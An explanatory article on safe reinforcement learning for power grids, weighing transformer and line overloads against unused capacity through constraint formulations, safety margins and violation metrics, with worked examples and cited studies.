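# Constraint violation and unused capacity in safe reinforcement learning for power grids

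## Grid limits, unused capacity and learned controllers

Safe reinforcement learning methods train controllers to pursue a goal while staying within limits. Researchers use them on electrical grids to train controllers that charge vehicles, run batteries, set solar inverters (the devices that connect panels to the grid) or relieve congested power lines. In tests, these controllers tend to err by either pushing more power through equipment than its limits allow or staying so far below the limits that capacity goes unused while people wait for it.

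### Why grid equipment has limits

Power plants generate electricity at 5 to 34.5 kilovolts (kV), according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *How It Works* (2023). Substation transformers raise the voltage, because transmission at high voltage loses less energy, and transmission lines carry the power between regions at 115 to 765 kV. Near a town, another substation lowers the voltage again. Feeders, the main circuits of the local distribution network, then carry the power to small transformers close to customers, which lower it to wall-socket voltage. *Distribution Transformer Demand*, a fact sheet from the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL), estimates that the United States has 60 to 80 million of these distribution transformers. About four in five are small, rated at 10 to 50 kilovolt-amperes (kVA), where one kVA is close to one kilowatt for ordinary household loads.

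Heat from the current sets most of the limits on lines and transformers. A hot overhead line sags toward the ground. *Variable Transmission Line Ratings* (Gentle, Alam and colleagues, 2024) lists conductor damage, electric shock and fire among the hazards, and engineers therefore compute a line's rating from the wire's maximum allowed operating temperature. In a transformer, the weak point is the insulation around the windings. *A Thermal-Electrical Co-Optimization Framework for Active Distribution Grids* (2026) uses the standard ageing model, in which the insulation ages at its nominal rate when the winding's hottest spot is at 110 °C, and the rate grows exponentially with that temperature.

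A thermal limit is thus less strict than it looks. Operators use emergency ratings as well as normal ones, and Gentle and colleagues describe some that allow a higher flow for 15 to 30 minutes and others that allow it for two to four hours. The normal rating is also conservative. *Benefits of Dynamic Thermal Rating for Distribution Transformers Under Accelerated Load Growth* (Wang, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers traditionally set it at the load the equipment can carry without overheating in the region's worst weather. The same team compared loadings across several US test feeders and found that the transformers near customers run closer to their ratings than the lines do. These transformers are often the first components to reach their limits when households on a street buy electric cars and heat pumps.

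Voltage limits come from customers' appliances, which work properly only within a band around the voltage they were designed for. Low voltage makes lights flicker and motors malfunction, and high voltage can damage appliances or shorten their lives. US utilities such as Idaho Power aim to stay within 5% of the nominal value (Idaho Power, *Proper Service Voltage Ranges*). New Zealand's limit was 230 volts plus or minus 6% when its business ministry, MBIE, consulted on widening it. Staying within such a band takes work because voltage at a house typically falls when nearby demand rises and climbs when nearby generation rises (MBIE, *The context*). In *The case for change*, MBIE expects rooftop solar on most of the country's local networks to reach the voltage limit first, and vehicle charging to reach the transformer's thermal limit first.

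### One transformer and two failures

We use one example throughout, with invented numbers. A transformer has a limit of 100 kW (treating kVA and kW as equal). The houses it supplies draw 60 kW, which the controller cannot control. That leaves 40 kW of headroom, which is the part of a component's limit not used by load outside the controller's command at a given moment. Several electric cars are waiting to charge, and together they could draw 50 kW or more.

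A controller that sends 50 kW to the cars brings the transformer to 110 kW, which is 10 kW over its limit. Over an hour, this adds up to 10 kWh of overload. A controller that sends 20 kW brings the transformer to 80 kW and leaves 20 kW unused, so the drivers miss out on 20 kWh over an hour. If the transformer's limit and the other load on it are both known, subtracting the load from the limit gives the right answer, 40 kW, without machine learning.

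Overload is loading above the limit in force, measured in kW at an instant or in kWh over a period. A controller is over-conservative when it leaves capacity unused that another controller with the same information could have used within the limits. A controller without a reading of the household load may have good reason to send less than 40 kW, so the capacity it leaves unused is not necessarily waste.

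The two failures affect different people. Equipment owners pay for the damage from overload. In the United States, these are mostly utilities, more than 3,000 of which own the majority of distribution transformers, according to NREL. By the cost formula that Wang and colleagues fitted, a 100 kVA single-phase transformer costs about $7,800 to buy, and they assume the same amount again for transport, installation and removal of the old one. The sum is modest for one street but adds up for a utility that serves thousands. Customers can also lose power if the equipment fails. An outage on the high-voltage network is more serious because it can spread over several states and affect hospitals and water treatment plants.

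When grid capacity goes unused, some drivers leave with partly charged batteries, and solar owners lose income through curtailment, the holding back of renewable output that could have been produced. Unused capacity also raises everyone's electricity bills. FERC (2020), the US federal energy regulator, wrote in a proposal on line ratings that these ratings directly affect the cost of wholesale energy. When a line counts as full, more expensive plants on the far side of it have to run. After the Pennsylvania utility PPL Electric began rating one congested line by measured weather, Gentle and colleagues report, congestion costs were about $64 million lower the next winter than the winter before. That gives a rough idea of what unused capacity on a single line can cost, though differences between the two winters may explain part of the drop.

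### Learning a policy by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by acting and receiving a score. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop that repeats at each time step. The controller receives the state, a set of measurements of the system, and chooses an action. The system then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that rates the result. The rule for choosing an action from the state is called the policy, and today it is usually a neural network.

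At the transformer in the illustration, the state might hold the time of day, the household load and a list of the chargers in use. The action is the power sent to each charger. The reward could be the energy delivered in that step. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The expectation averages over everything the controller cannot foresee, such as arrivals and weather. *A Critical Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Techniques in Smart Grid Applications* (Bui, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes gradient ascent as the usual method. The training program estimates how $J$ would change with each of the network's parameters,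 moves all of them a small step in the direction that raises $J$, and repeats.

The controller has to try some bad actions to learn which ones are good. Early in training its choices are close to random, and it may well send 90 kW into the 40 kW of headroom. This does no harm in a simulator, but Yu and colleagues write that random exploration on a real grid could cause serious accidents. Nearly all grid controllers therefore learn in simulators. Because the simulated grid differs from the real one, a controller that did well in training can do worse on the real grid.

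### Adding a budget for violations

The formula above has no term for the transformer. If the reward counts only energy delivered, the best policy charges every car at full power. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each overload, but this combines energy delivered and overload in a single number, and somebody has to decide in advance how many kWh of charging one kWh of overload is worth.

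The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, keeps them apart. It is a sequential decision problem with a reward to maximise and one or more expected costs to keep under a budget:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\le d$$

The function $c$ gives the cost of each step, for instance the overload in kWh, and $d$ is the constraint budget, the amount of violation the problem allows. A problem can have several such costs, each with its own budget. Because the budget limits the average cost, a positive budget can permit occasional large overloads that an engineer might not accept. Without discounting, 1 kWh of overload every day and 100 kWh on one day in a hundred have the same expected cost. Bui and colleagues therefore distinguish a stricter variant in which the cost of every step must stay under a limit.

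*Power Setpoint Tracking for Large-Scale EV Charging* (Sajedi-Hosseini, Fujisawa and colleagues, November 2026) illustrates the definition with an operator who buys electricity a day ahead and must then follow the purchased profile. The reward is the negative squared difference between the power delivered and the profile's power, with the latter capped at what the connected cars could absorb. One cost is the day's overload energy summed over all transformers, with a budget of zero. The other is the average shortfall in the cars' charge at departure. Without this second cost, a controller could protect the transformers by barely charging the cars and lose only some tracking accuracy.

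The same formulation applies to much larger problems. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) casts five grid tasks as CMDPs to create a common test for learning methods. In one task, the controller switches 54 generators on and off and sets their output on a standard 118-node test network, in half-hour steps over a day. Its reward is the negative of the operating cost, and line overloads and reserve power shortfalls count as two separate constraint costs.

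### What optimisation already does, and the case for learning

Grid operators have long had good tools to search for the cheapest schedule that satisfies a network's equations and limits, provided an engineer can write these down. Bui and colleagues list the main ones: mixed-integer programming for on/off switches and known data, robust optimisation for the worst case in a set, stochastic optimisation for a range of scenarios, and model predictive control, which plans some hours ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, credit these methods with two strengths that learned controllers mostly lack. Once the solver has converged, the solution satisfies the constraints as written, and an engineer can trace an odd result back through the equations.

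The arguments for learned controllers are that they are fast, can handle uncertainty and can work where no grid model is available. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues compute a full dispatch for 600 charging ports in at most 2.3 milliseconds on one thread of a laptop processor, because a trained policy needs only a single pass through its neural network. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active Distribution System Model Predictive Control* (2026) reports about 53 milliseconds for each 15-minute control interval, with voltage security similar to that of optimal power flow, the standard optimisation of a network's flows. A solver that took a minute would also keep up with 15-minute intervals, so speed is a deciding advantage only where networks are very large or intervals very short.

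Missing information seems the better argument for learned controllers. Model predictive control for charging requires each car's departure time and energy demand, and operators of public chargers rarely know either. A learned policy can pick up regularities from many simulated days and act on what it observes. Su and colleagues add that solar and wind make the uncertainty harder to describe in equations, and that some behaviour, such as bidding in electricity markets, has no explicit model at all. However, a policy trained in a simulator depends on whoever built the simulator. "Model-free" means that the learning method does not use the equations directly, but somebody usually still had to write them.

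### How the field describes the problem

At the transformer with 60 kW of known load, exceeding the limit and staying too far below it are both plain mistakes. Real controllers make them because the household load in the next interval is uncertain, training stops at a policy that is only roughly optimal, and the grid model used in training is incomplete. Any of these can push a controller over the limit, and guarding against them can leave it too far below. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports that, in the same set of tests, plain learned policies were brittle under stress and methods concerned only with safety were overly conservative.

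Yu and colleagues date the first use of safe reinforcement learning on power systems to 2020, when it was used to schedule vehicle charging. Several reviews now cover the field, including Jin's 162-page survey, *Reinforcement Learning Meets the Power Grid* (2025), and a review of switching lines and substations by van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Bui and colleagues group the work by application, from single converters and batteries up to transmission systems. Su and colleagues group it by where the method handles safety: in the reward, in the learning process (for instance through a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty per unit of violation that training adjusts), or in the structure of the controller, where a safety filter can replace an action that would lead to a violation. A back-off, a margin subtracted from the true limit,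 can be combined with any of these approaches.

The reviews all treat violation as the problem to solve and mention unused capacity mostly as a side effect. Su and colleagues mention it when they discuss penalties in the reward. If the penalty is too small, the controller may ignore the limits, and if it is too large, the controller may become overly conservative. The CMDP likewise emphasizes violation, which has its own term and budget, while unused capacity counts only as far as it lowers the reward or breaks another constraint, such as the minimum battery charge for drivers' cars. One method in Su and colleagues' review has a guaranteed 100% safety rate on distribution grids, but in the illustration, a controller that never charged a car would also reach 100%.

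## Writing the limit as a constraint and setting its margin

The 100 kW rating on the transformer's nameplate only partly defines the limit. The transformer does not fail at 101 kW, and the household load that determines how much of the 100 kW is free is only a forecast. Whoever formulates the control problem must decide what the limit protects, how strictly it applies and how much margin to leave for error. These decisions determine much of the balance between overload and unused capacity before training starts.

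### What a rating protects

A transformer's rating protects its insulation. The standard ageing model, mentioned above, gives the rate of ageing relative to normal as

$$F(\theta)=\exp\Big(\frac{15000}{383}-\frac{15000}{\theta+273}\Big)$$

where $\theta$ is the temperature of the winding's hottest spot in °C. At 110 °C the rate is 1. An hour at 120 °C uses up about 2.7 hours of insulation life, and an hour at 100 °C only about 21 minutes. The loading guides that standards bodies publish for transformers rest on this arithmetic. They permit loads above the nameplate for limited periods if the transformer starts cool enough or its owner accepts the loss of life. They also cap the hot-spot temperature, because very hot insulation can release gas bubbles and fail at once.

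Ageing adds up over time, so a cumulative limit suits it, but kilowatt-hours of overload are a crude measure of ageing. An hour at 20 kW over the rating does more than twice the damage of an hour at 10 kW over, and a small overload on a freezing night may do no extra damage.

For an overhead line the danger is sag, which depends on how hot the wire is now. Rabecq, Lee and Sun (2025), in *Dynamic Line Ratings in AC Optimal Power Flow*, start from the wire's heat balance:

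$$m\,c\,\frac{dT}{d\tau}=R\,I^2+q_{\text{sun}}-q_{\text{wind}}(T)-q_{\text{rad}}(T)$$

Here $m$ is the wire's mass, $c$ its specific heat and $T$ its temperature. The current $I$ heats the wire through its resistance $R$, the sun adds heat, and wind and radiation carry heat away. If current and weather stay constant, the temperature moves towards the value at which heating and cooling balance. A conventional rating is the current for which this final temperature equals the maximum allowed. The wire takes roughly 20 to 60 minutes to reach its final temperature, but grid operators often issue new instructions to power plants every five minutes. A line that starts cool can therefore carry more than its rating for one interval without getting too hot. Rabecq and colleagues constrained the temperature itself in a simulation of a 2,000-node Texas grid, which gave them headroom. A learned controller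 could use the same allowance only if its observations included the line's temperature or its recent loading.

Voltage responds almost immediately to changes in load and generation, so the natural limit is a band that applies at all times. *The Importance of Technical Distribution Network Limits in Dynamic Operating Envelopes* (Antić, Geth and Capuder, 2023) uses 0.94 to 1.10 times the nominal voltage for an Australian network and 0.90 to 1.10 for a Croatian one. It also sets a 2% cap on unbalance between the three phases, which many network models leave out.

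### Limits that change with weather and load

A static limit is the same at all hours, and engineers usually set it for unfavorable weather. A dynamic line rating is instead computed from measured or forecast weather. According to *Unlocking Transmission Flexibility under Uncertainty* (2025), static ratings can leave transmission lines underused by up to 30%. Wind speed affects the dynamic rating most, because wind does much of the cooling. But *Sensitivity Analysis of Dynamic Line Rating for ACSR Conductors using IEEE-738* (2026) cites a study of extreme heat in which a line's true capacity fell below its static rating. A dynamic rating would be lower in such hours, when the static limit allows more current than the line can safely carry.

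The fall in PPL Electric's congestion costs, described above, came from a real line, but most other estimates come from simulation. In Rabecq and colleagues' simulated Texas grid, generation costs during congestion were significantly lower than with static ratings, assuming the operator had complete weather data. But a rating for tomorrow has to rely on a forecast. If the wind drops unexpectedly, the rating will be too high, possibly at the hour of peak demand, so some forecast-based methods subtract a safety factor.

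On local networks, the counterpart is the dynamic operating envelope, a range of permitted import and export at a customer's connection that the network company updates over time. It would replace fixed limits such as one Queensland network company's 5 kW cap on small customers' exports, an example given in *Development and Validation of a Dynamic Operating Envelopes-enabled Demand Response Scheme* (Lankeshwara, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). Such caps are based on combinations of load and generation that rarely occur.

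de Carvalho, Capitanescu and colleagues (2026), in *Allocation of Dynamic Operating Envelopes in Radial Distribution Networks*, work through a feeder small enough to check by hand. A 20 kVA transformer supplies two connection points in a row, each drawing 4.8 kW and 2 kvar of reactive power, which delivers no net energy but still loads the equipment. The headroom for extra consumption is

$$\sqrt{20^2-4^2}-9.6\approx 10\ \text{kW}$$

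This is the subtraction from the running example with a correction for reactive power. The export headroom is larger, 29.2 kW, because exported power first has to cancel the local load. Including losses in the wires lowers the import headroom to 9.1 kW.

With a 100 kVA transformer in its place, voltage becomes the binding limit. The simpler calculation without losses then allows 32.8 kW of extra consumption at the nearer point. The farther point could draw only about half as much, because its power crosses twice the resistance. An envelope that maximises the total therefore allocates all the extra consumption to the nearer customer. A feeder's capacity depends on which customers use it, and a network company that wants to share it fairly has to accept a smaller total.

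Antić and colleagues estimated how much more export envelopes allow, using smart-meter data for 43 customers on the Croatian network and 63 on the Australian one. National caps allowed total exports of 3,798 kWh a day on the Croatian network and 7,560 kWh on the Australian one. Envelopes that kept exports within every network limit allowed 6,109 kWh (61% more) and 9,593 kWh (27% more). These totals are permitted exports over all 24 hours, and solar panels could use only the daytime part. When the same calculation ignored current limits, the Croatian total rose to 63,349 kWh, about ten times what the network could carry. A controller trained on a model that omits a limit could likewise allow too much export.

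### Four forms of constraint

Let $C$ be the overload in kWh that a policy causes over some period, such as a day, and let $c_t$ be the overload in step $t$. The usual ways to restrict it are:

$$\text{Expected cumulative cost:}\quad \mathbb{E}[C]\le d$$

$$\text{Chance constraint:}\quad \Pr(C>d)\le \eta$$

$$\text{Conditional value at risk:}\quad \min_{z}\Big\{z+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-z,\,0)\big]\Big\}\le d$$

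$$\text{Hard limit:}\quad c_t\le 0\ \text{ at every step } t$$

The CMDP constrains the expected cumulative cost. A chance constraint requires the overload to stay within $d$ with probability at least $1-\eta$. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean over the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes, such as the worst 20% of days.

The table applies one invented version of each constraint to three controllers over ten days.

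| Daily overload | Mean at most 1 kWh | At most 10% of days above 2 kWh | Mean of worst 20% at most 3 kWh | No overload at any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 kWh every day | Fails (1.5) | Passes (0%) | Passes (1.5) | Fails |
| 8 kWh on one day, none on nine | Passes (0.8) | Passes (10%) | Fails (4) | Fails |
| 2.5 kWh on three days, none on seven | Passes (0.75) | Fails (30%) | Passes (2.5) | Fails |

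Each controller fails a different one of the first three tests. The chance constraint ignores the size of a breach, so it would treat an 80 kWh breach the same as the 8 kWh one. That may be acceptable when a breach makes lights flicker, but hardly when it overloads a transformer. The European voltage standard EN 50160 is roughly a chance constraint, requiring ten-minute average voltages to stay within 10% of nominal for 95% of each week.

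CVaR takes the size of violations into account, and it is stricter than a chance constraint with the same numbers. If the worst 10% of days average no more than 2 kWh, then at most 10% of days can exceed 2 kWh. When the real requirement is a probability, this strictness can lead to more caution than the requirement calls for. Stratigakos, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-calibrated prediction sets for robust power system operations*, scheduled power plants and reserves on a five-node network with wind farms. Two comparison methods used a CVaR penalty in training. Their target was to meet all limits 70% of the time, but they met them at least 94% of the time.

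The period over which $C$ is summed can matter as much as the form of the constraint. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management*, simulated a year in a Wellington house with an electric car, a battery and a heat pump. Their chance constraints add up violations over each week and allow 10% of weeks to exceed the budget. A model predictive controller satisfied both constraints, although the house was outside its comfort range for 1,443 hours of the year and the car left undercharged on four days. Yuan, Wang and colleagues rejected the controller because they also required the car to be ready every day.

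The same team compared forms of constraint on the car's charge, with its run-time protection switched off. Under an expected-cost constraint, the learned controller exceeded the weekly budget in 65% of weeks. This type of constraint limits only the average, so a controller that exactly meets its budget on average can easily exceed it in half the weeks. A chance constraint cut the share to 18%, and the annual cost of running the house rose from NZ$2,883 to NZ$2,997.

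Hard limits are closest to what grid engineers usually mean by a limit. Wu, Scaglione and Arnold (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Dynamic Optimal Power Flow Control*, point out that most constrained learning methods bound a sum over time, whereas voltage and battery limits have to hold at each step. In theory, an expected cost with a budget of zero is equivalent to a hard limit, because overload is never negative and can average zero only if it practically never happens. During training, however, the Lagrange multiplier can never fall if the budget is zero.

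A hard limit also has to be achievable. If the houses alone draw 105 kW, no charging command can bring the transformer's load under 100 kW. The constraint should then require the controller to add nothing to the overload, or training will penalise it for an overload it cannot prevent.

### Deriving the back-off

The running example assumed that the controller knows the headroom is 40 kW. Suppose now that it has only a forecast, and that the true headroom $H$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu=40$ kW and standard deviation $\sigma=5$ kW. The controller sends $u$ kW to the cars, and an overload occurs if $H$ turns out smaller than $u$. A chance constraint on each decision requires

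$$\Pr(H<u)=\Phi\Big(\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}\Big)\le\eta$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Solving for $u$ gives

$$u\le\mu-z_\eta\,\sigma,\qquad z_\eta=\Phi^{-1}(1-\eta)$$

The term $z_\eta\sigma$ is the back-off. For a 5% chance of violation $z_\eta$ is 1.645, and for 0.1% it is 3.09.

| Standard deviation of forecast error | Allowed chance of violation | Back-off | Power for the cars |
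|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kW | 5% | 8.2 kW | 31.8 kW |
| 5 kW | 0.1% | 15.5 kW | 24.5 kW |
| 2.5 kW | 5% | 4.1 kW | 35.9 kW |
| 2.5 kW | 0.1% | 7.7 kW | 32.3 kW |

With the original forecast, lowering the violation probability from 5% to 0.1% reduces the power the controller can send by 7.3 kW. If the forecast error is halved, the controller can meet the 0.1% limit and still send more power than it could at 5% with the original forecast. A better load forecast, or a meter on the transformer, can therefore reduce both violations and unused capacity, which changing $\eta$ alone cannot do. The choice between 5% and 0.1% depends on how serious an overload is compared with undelivered charging.

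The remaining overloads are small under these assumptions. At 31.8 kW, the overload on the 100 kW transformer averages about 0.1 kW across all cases and about 2.1 kW when one occurs. With a longer-tailed distribution, the same 5% chance of overload would come with much larger overloads.

If forecast errors in different hours were independent, a controller that sent the cars 31.8 kW around the clock, with a 5% chance of overload each hour, would have a 71% chance of at least one overload in 24 hours. Reducing that daily chance to 5% would require an hourly chance of about 0.2%, which would leave only 25.7 kW for the cars. Forecast errors tend to persist, since a cold evening raises demand for several hours, so the power that gives a 5% daily chance lies between 25.7 and 31.8 kW.

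Forecasts are also more accurate at some hours than others. If the standard deviation is 5 kW in the evening but 2 kW at night, a constant back-off of 8.2 kW wastes 4.9 kW of capacity during every night hour. The back-off must also cover the learned controller's own errors, because the controller never follows the tightened limit perfectly. The vehicle-charging case below shows how such back-offs performed in tests.

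### When the distribution itself is in doubt

The formula assumes a normal distribution, and its accuracy depends on that assumption. One alternative, the robust constraint, uses no probabilities and requires the limit to hold for every outcome in a chosen set. If the engineer is confident only that the headroom will be between 25 and 55 kW, the cars get 25 kW.

A distributionally robust constraint keeps the probability but applies it to a whole set $\mathcal{P}$ of distributions:

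$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\Pr_{H\sim P}(H<u)\le\eta$$

Suppose the engineer still believes in a normal distribution but allows its mean to be as low as 37 kW and its standard deviation as high as 7 kW. The worst case for a 5% violation chance then permits 25.5 kW. Suppose instead that the engineer trusts the mean of 40 and the standard deviation of 5 but not the shape. Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the tail of any distribution with a given mean and variance, gives

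$$u\le\mu-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}}$$

At 5% this permits 18.2 kW, compared with 31.8 kW for the normal distribution. At 0.1% the back-off is 158 kW, which leaves no power for the cars. Adding distributions to the set can't improve the worst case, so it never frees capacity and usually reduces it, and protecting against every conceivable distribution would mean switching the chargers off.

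Many recent methods therefore use a set of distributions close to the one fitted to data. They often measure closeness by the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Yuan and colleagues show that their robust chance constraint holds if the expected cost stays under a reduced budget:

$$\mathbb{E}[C]\le d-\epsilon L-\frac{B}{\sqrt{\eta}}$$

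Here $\epsilon$ is the radius of the set, $L$ is how much the cost can change with the scenario, and $B$ is half the range of possible costs. The term $\epsilon L$ is the margin for uncertainty about the distribution, and $B/\sqrt{\eta}$ is the margin for rare bad outcomes. In the house studied, $\epsilon L$ takes up 29% of the car's weekly budget and covers a shift of about 15 minutes in one departure or 5 km in one trip, a small change in a family's habits.

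*A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines a Wasserstein set with a hard feeder limit. Its simulator sends 1,000 electric ride-hailing cars to passengers drawn from New York taxi records. The cars charge at 150 stations with five ports each, and total charging power may not exceed 7,000 kW. Every five minutes, the policy proposes an action for each car (take a passenger, move or charge), and an optimisation program turns the proposals into a plan that satisfies the limits. The team trained the policy on 24 days of trips and tested it on seven others.

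Both failures appear among the methods compared. Soft actor-critic, a standard learning method run without the optimisation step, peaked at 14,465 kW, more than twice the limit. MAPPO, which treats each car as a separate learner, peaked at about 3,000 kW, or 43% of the limit. The new controller peaked at 6,999 kW and earned a net profit of $1.22 million, while the other two earned $0.63 million and $0.67 million.

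However, the 6,999 kW peak is weak evidence about margins. The simulated feeder supplies only the cars and has a fixed, known limit, so its headroom is never uncertain and the controller needs no back-off. The robust set covers uncertainty in passenger demand and travel times. MAPPO's low peak does not prove that it wasted capacity either. It earned the least revenue of all the methods, so its fleet may have driven less and needed less charging.

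Most of the gain over the other methods came from the optimisation step. Profit fell to $0.66 million without it, but only to $1.18 million without the robust training. When the team kept the robust training but ignored the city's geography in measuring distances between scenarios, profit was $1.14 million, lower than without robust training. A gap that small might be due to chance differences between training runs. If it is real, the shape of the set matters as well as its size, because a controller loses profit by preparing for implausible shifts in demand.

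### Margins calibrated on past errors

Conformal prediction sets the margin from recorded errors without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. In the running example, the engineer would collect 99 past forecasts, record how much each overestimated the headroom, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. The 95th error becomes the back-off. In general, with $n$ records and an allowed failure rate $\epsilon$, the method uses the error at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$. The next error then exceeds the margin with probability at most $\epsilon$, provided that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

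The method needs at least $1/\epsilon-1$ records for a failure rate of $\epsilon$, which is 19 records at 5% and 999 at 0.1%. At one record a day, collecting 999 takes almost three years. By then half the households on the street may have bought heat pumps, and the old errors would no longer resemble the new ones.

Taghieh and Park (2026), in *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control*, tested such margins in a simulated network with three generators, where each generator's frequency should stay within 0.5 Hz of nominal after a fault. Their controller plans ahead with a model fitted to data instead of using a reinforcement learning policy, but it also requires choosing a margin. At each step, it issues a certificate if the predicted frequency stays inside the 0.5 Hz band by at least the margin.

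A constant margin, calibrated on simulated faults, was 1.42 Hz at its largest, so much wider than the band that the controller never issued a certificate. Taghieh and Park then trained a neural network to predict the error's size from the latest measurements and used the conformal method only to scale the network's output. The median margin fell to 0.45 Hz, and the controller certified 47% of steps. The error stayed within the margin throughout 38 of 42 test scenarios, or 90.5%, against a target of 95%. Taghieh and Park calculate a 19% chance of four or more failures in 42 scenarios even when the guarantee holds.

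No certified step in those scenarios led to a breach, but the margin did not make breaches rarer. There were 356 with the learned margin and 313 with no margin, mostly during faults too severe for the controller's limited power to counter. The certificates failed in a test outside the calibration data, where breaches followed four certified steps in a row after one simulated line outage. The margin there was about 0.1 Hz, while the actual errors ranged from 0.12 to 0.25 Hz. A conformal guarantee covers only conditions like those in the calibration data, and an outage changes the network.

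Conformal margins can also be too cautious, because they are usually designed to contain the forecast error, while the operator cares about breaches. In the running example, an interval that contains the headroom 95% of the time runs from 30.2 to 49.8 kW. A controller that uses the lower end as its limit sends 30.2 kW and overloads the transformer only 2.5% of the time, because half of the errors outside the interval are harmless cases of more headroom than expected. With a 5% allowance, it could send 1.6 kW more. Using a separate interval for each quantity can also add excess caution, which *A Conformal Prediction-Based Chance-Constrained Programming Approach for 24/7 Carbon-Free Data Center Operation* (2025) addresses by calibrating several quantities jointly.

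Stratigakos and colleagues calibrate the size of the uncertainty set by counting breaches directly. For each candidate size, they compute the schedule it would have produced in each of about 1,500 past cases and check whether the actual wind output would have broken a limit. They then choose the smallest size with few enough breaches. Because a larger set changes the whole schedule, it can occasionally cause a breach that a smaller set avoided, so they count a case as a breach at a given size if it is a breach at that size or any larger one.

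On the five-node network, ordinary conformal calibration exceeded the reliability target by 8.5 percentage points on average, and calibration on breaches exceeded it by 4.0. On a 73-node network, the average distance from the target was 12.0 points with ordinary calibration and 6.8 with calibration on breaches. Ordinary calibration made operation about 0.7% more expensive on the small network and about 5% more expensive on the large one. Calibration on breaches leaves a smaller margin for error, and the version that was cheapest on the larger network fell short of the 90% and 95% targets there by less than a point each.

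### Margins on top of margins

Several people usually handle a limit before it reaches the controller, and each has reason to add a margin. Suppose the forecaster in the running example reports the cautious figure of 31.8 kW as the available headroom. The planner, unaware that this already includes a margin, keeps 10% in reserve and passes on 28.6 kW. The controller's designer subtracts another 5 kW for training errors, which leaves 23.6 kW for the cars. If the controller uses exactly that amount, the chance of overload is about 0.05%, a hundredth of what the forecaster intended, and the unused headroom averages 16.4 kW. The 100 kW rating may contain a further margin for bad weather.

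Summing separate margins is too cautious even when each covers a real and separate error. Suppose the household forecast has a standard deviation of 5 kW, the transformer model adds an error of 2 kW and the chargers' response adds 1 kW. Separate 5% margins for these errors add up to 13.2 kW. But independent errors partly cancel, and their combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{5^2+2^2+1^2}\approx5.5$ kW. A single margin of 9.0 kW therefore gives the same 5%, and the cars get 31.0 kW instead of 26.8 kW. This requires the forecaster to pass on the mean and spread of the forecast, and someone to be responsible for subtracting the single margin at the end.

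Yuan and colleagues measured how much the robust layer, with its reduced budget, adds to the cost of their full controller, which also has a guard that corrects actions at run time. With the guard in place, the car was ready every day with or without the robust layer, and the hours outside the comfort range were practically the same, at 103 and 104 a year. The robust layer raised the annual cost by NZ$164, from NZ$3,109 to NZ$3,273. This test used the travel patterns that the controller had trained on, so it did not measure how much the robust layer would help if the family's habits changed.

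## Measuring violations and unused capacity together

Yuan and colleagues recorded comfort, charging and cost over the same simulated year, so they could calculate the cost of using their robust layer. Judging any controller requires at least one measure of violations and one of unused capacity, both taken from the same days. All the usual measures are incomplete.

### Counting violations

Suppose the 100 kW transformer has three bad days, with a load reading every 15 minutes.

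| Overload during the day | Share of steps | Overload energy | Worst excess | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kW over for five hours | 20.8% | 10 kWh | 2 kW | 5 hours |
| 10 kW over for one hour | 4.2% | 10 kWh | 10 kW | 1 hour |
| 40 kW over for 15 minutes | 1.0% | 10 kWh | 40 kW | 15 minutes |

The overload energy is the same on all three days. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues, who use it as their main safety measure, define it as

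$$E_{\text{over}}=\sum_{t}\sum_{w}\max\big(P_{w,t}-\bar P_{w,t},\,0\big)\,\Delta t$$

where $P_{w,t}$ is the loading of transformer $w$ in step $t$, $\bar P_{w,t}$ is the limit in force and $\Delta t$ is the length of a step. By share of steps, the 40 kW spike is the mildest of the three days, and by worst excess it is the most severe. Emergency ratings restrict both the size and the duration of an overload, so comparing a day with such a rating requires the last two columns. Even these miss what happens between readings. Five minutes at 120 kW and ten at 87 kW average 98 kW, which counts as no overload.

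Violation rates also depend on the size of the network. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) counts a time step as a voltage violation if at least one bus (network node) is outside its limits, so one slightly low bus counts the same as thirty. The share of days with a violation has the same weakness. If each of 122 transformers overloaded on 1% of days, independently of the others, there would be an overload on 71% of days.

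A fixed tolerance for small violations is more lenient for small equipment than for large equipment. Sajedi-Hosseini and colleagues point out that a 10 kW tolerance is 24% of the limit of the 42 kW transformer in one of their tests, but between 1% and 11% of the limits in the other test. They therefore count every kilowatt above the limit and use tolerances only as a check.

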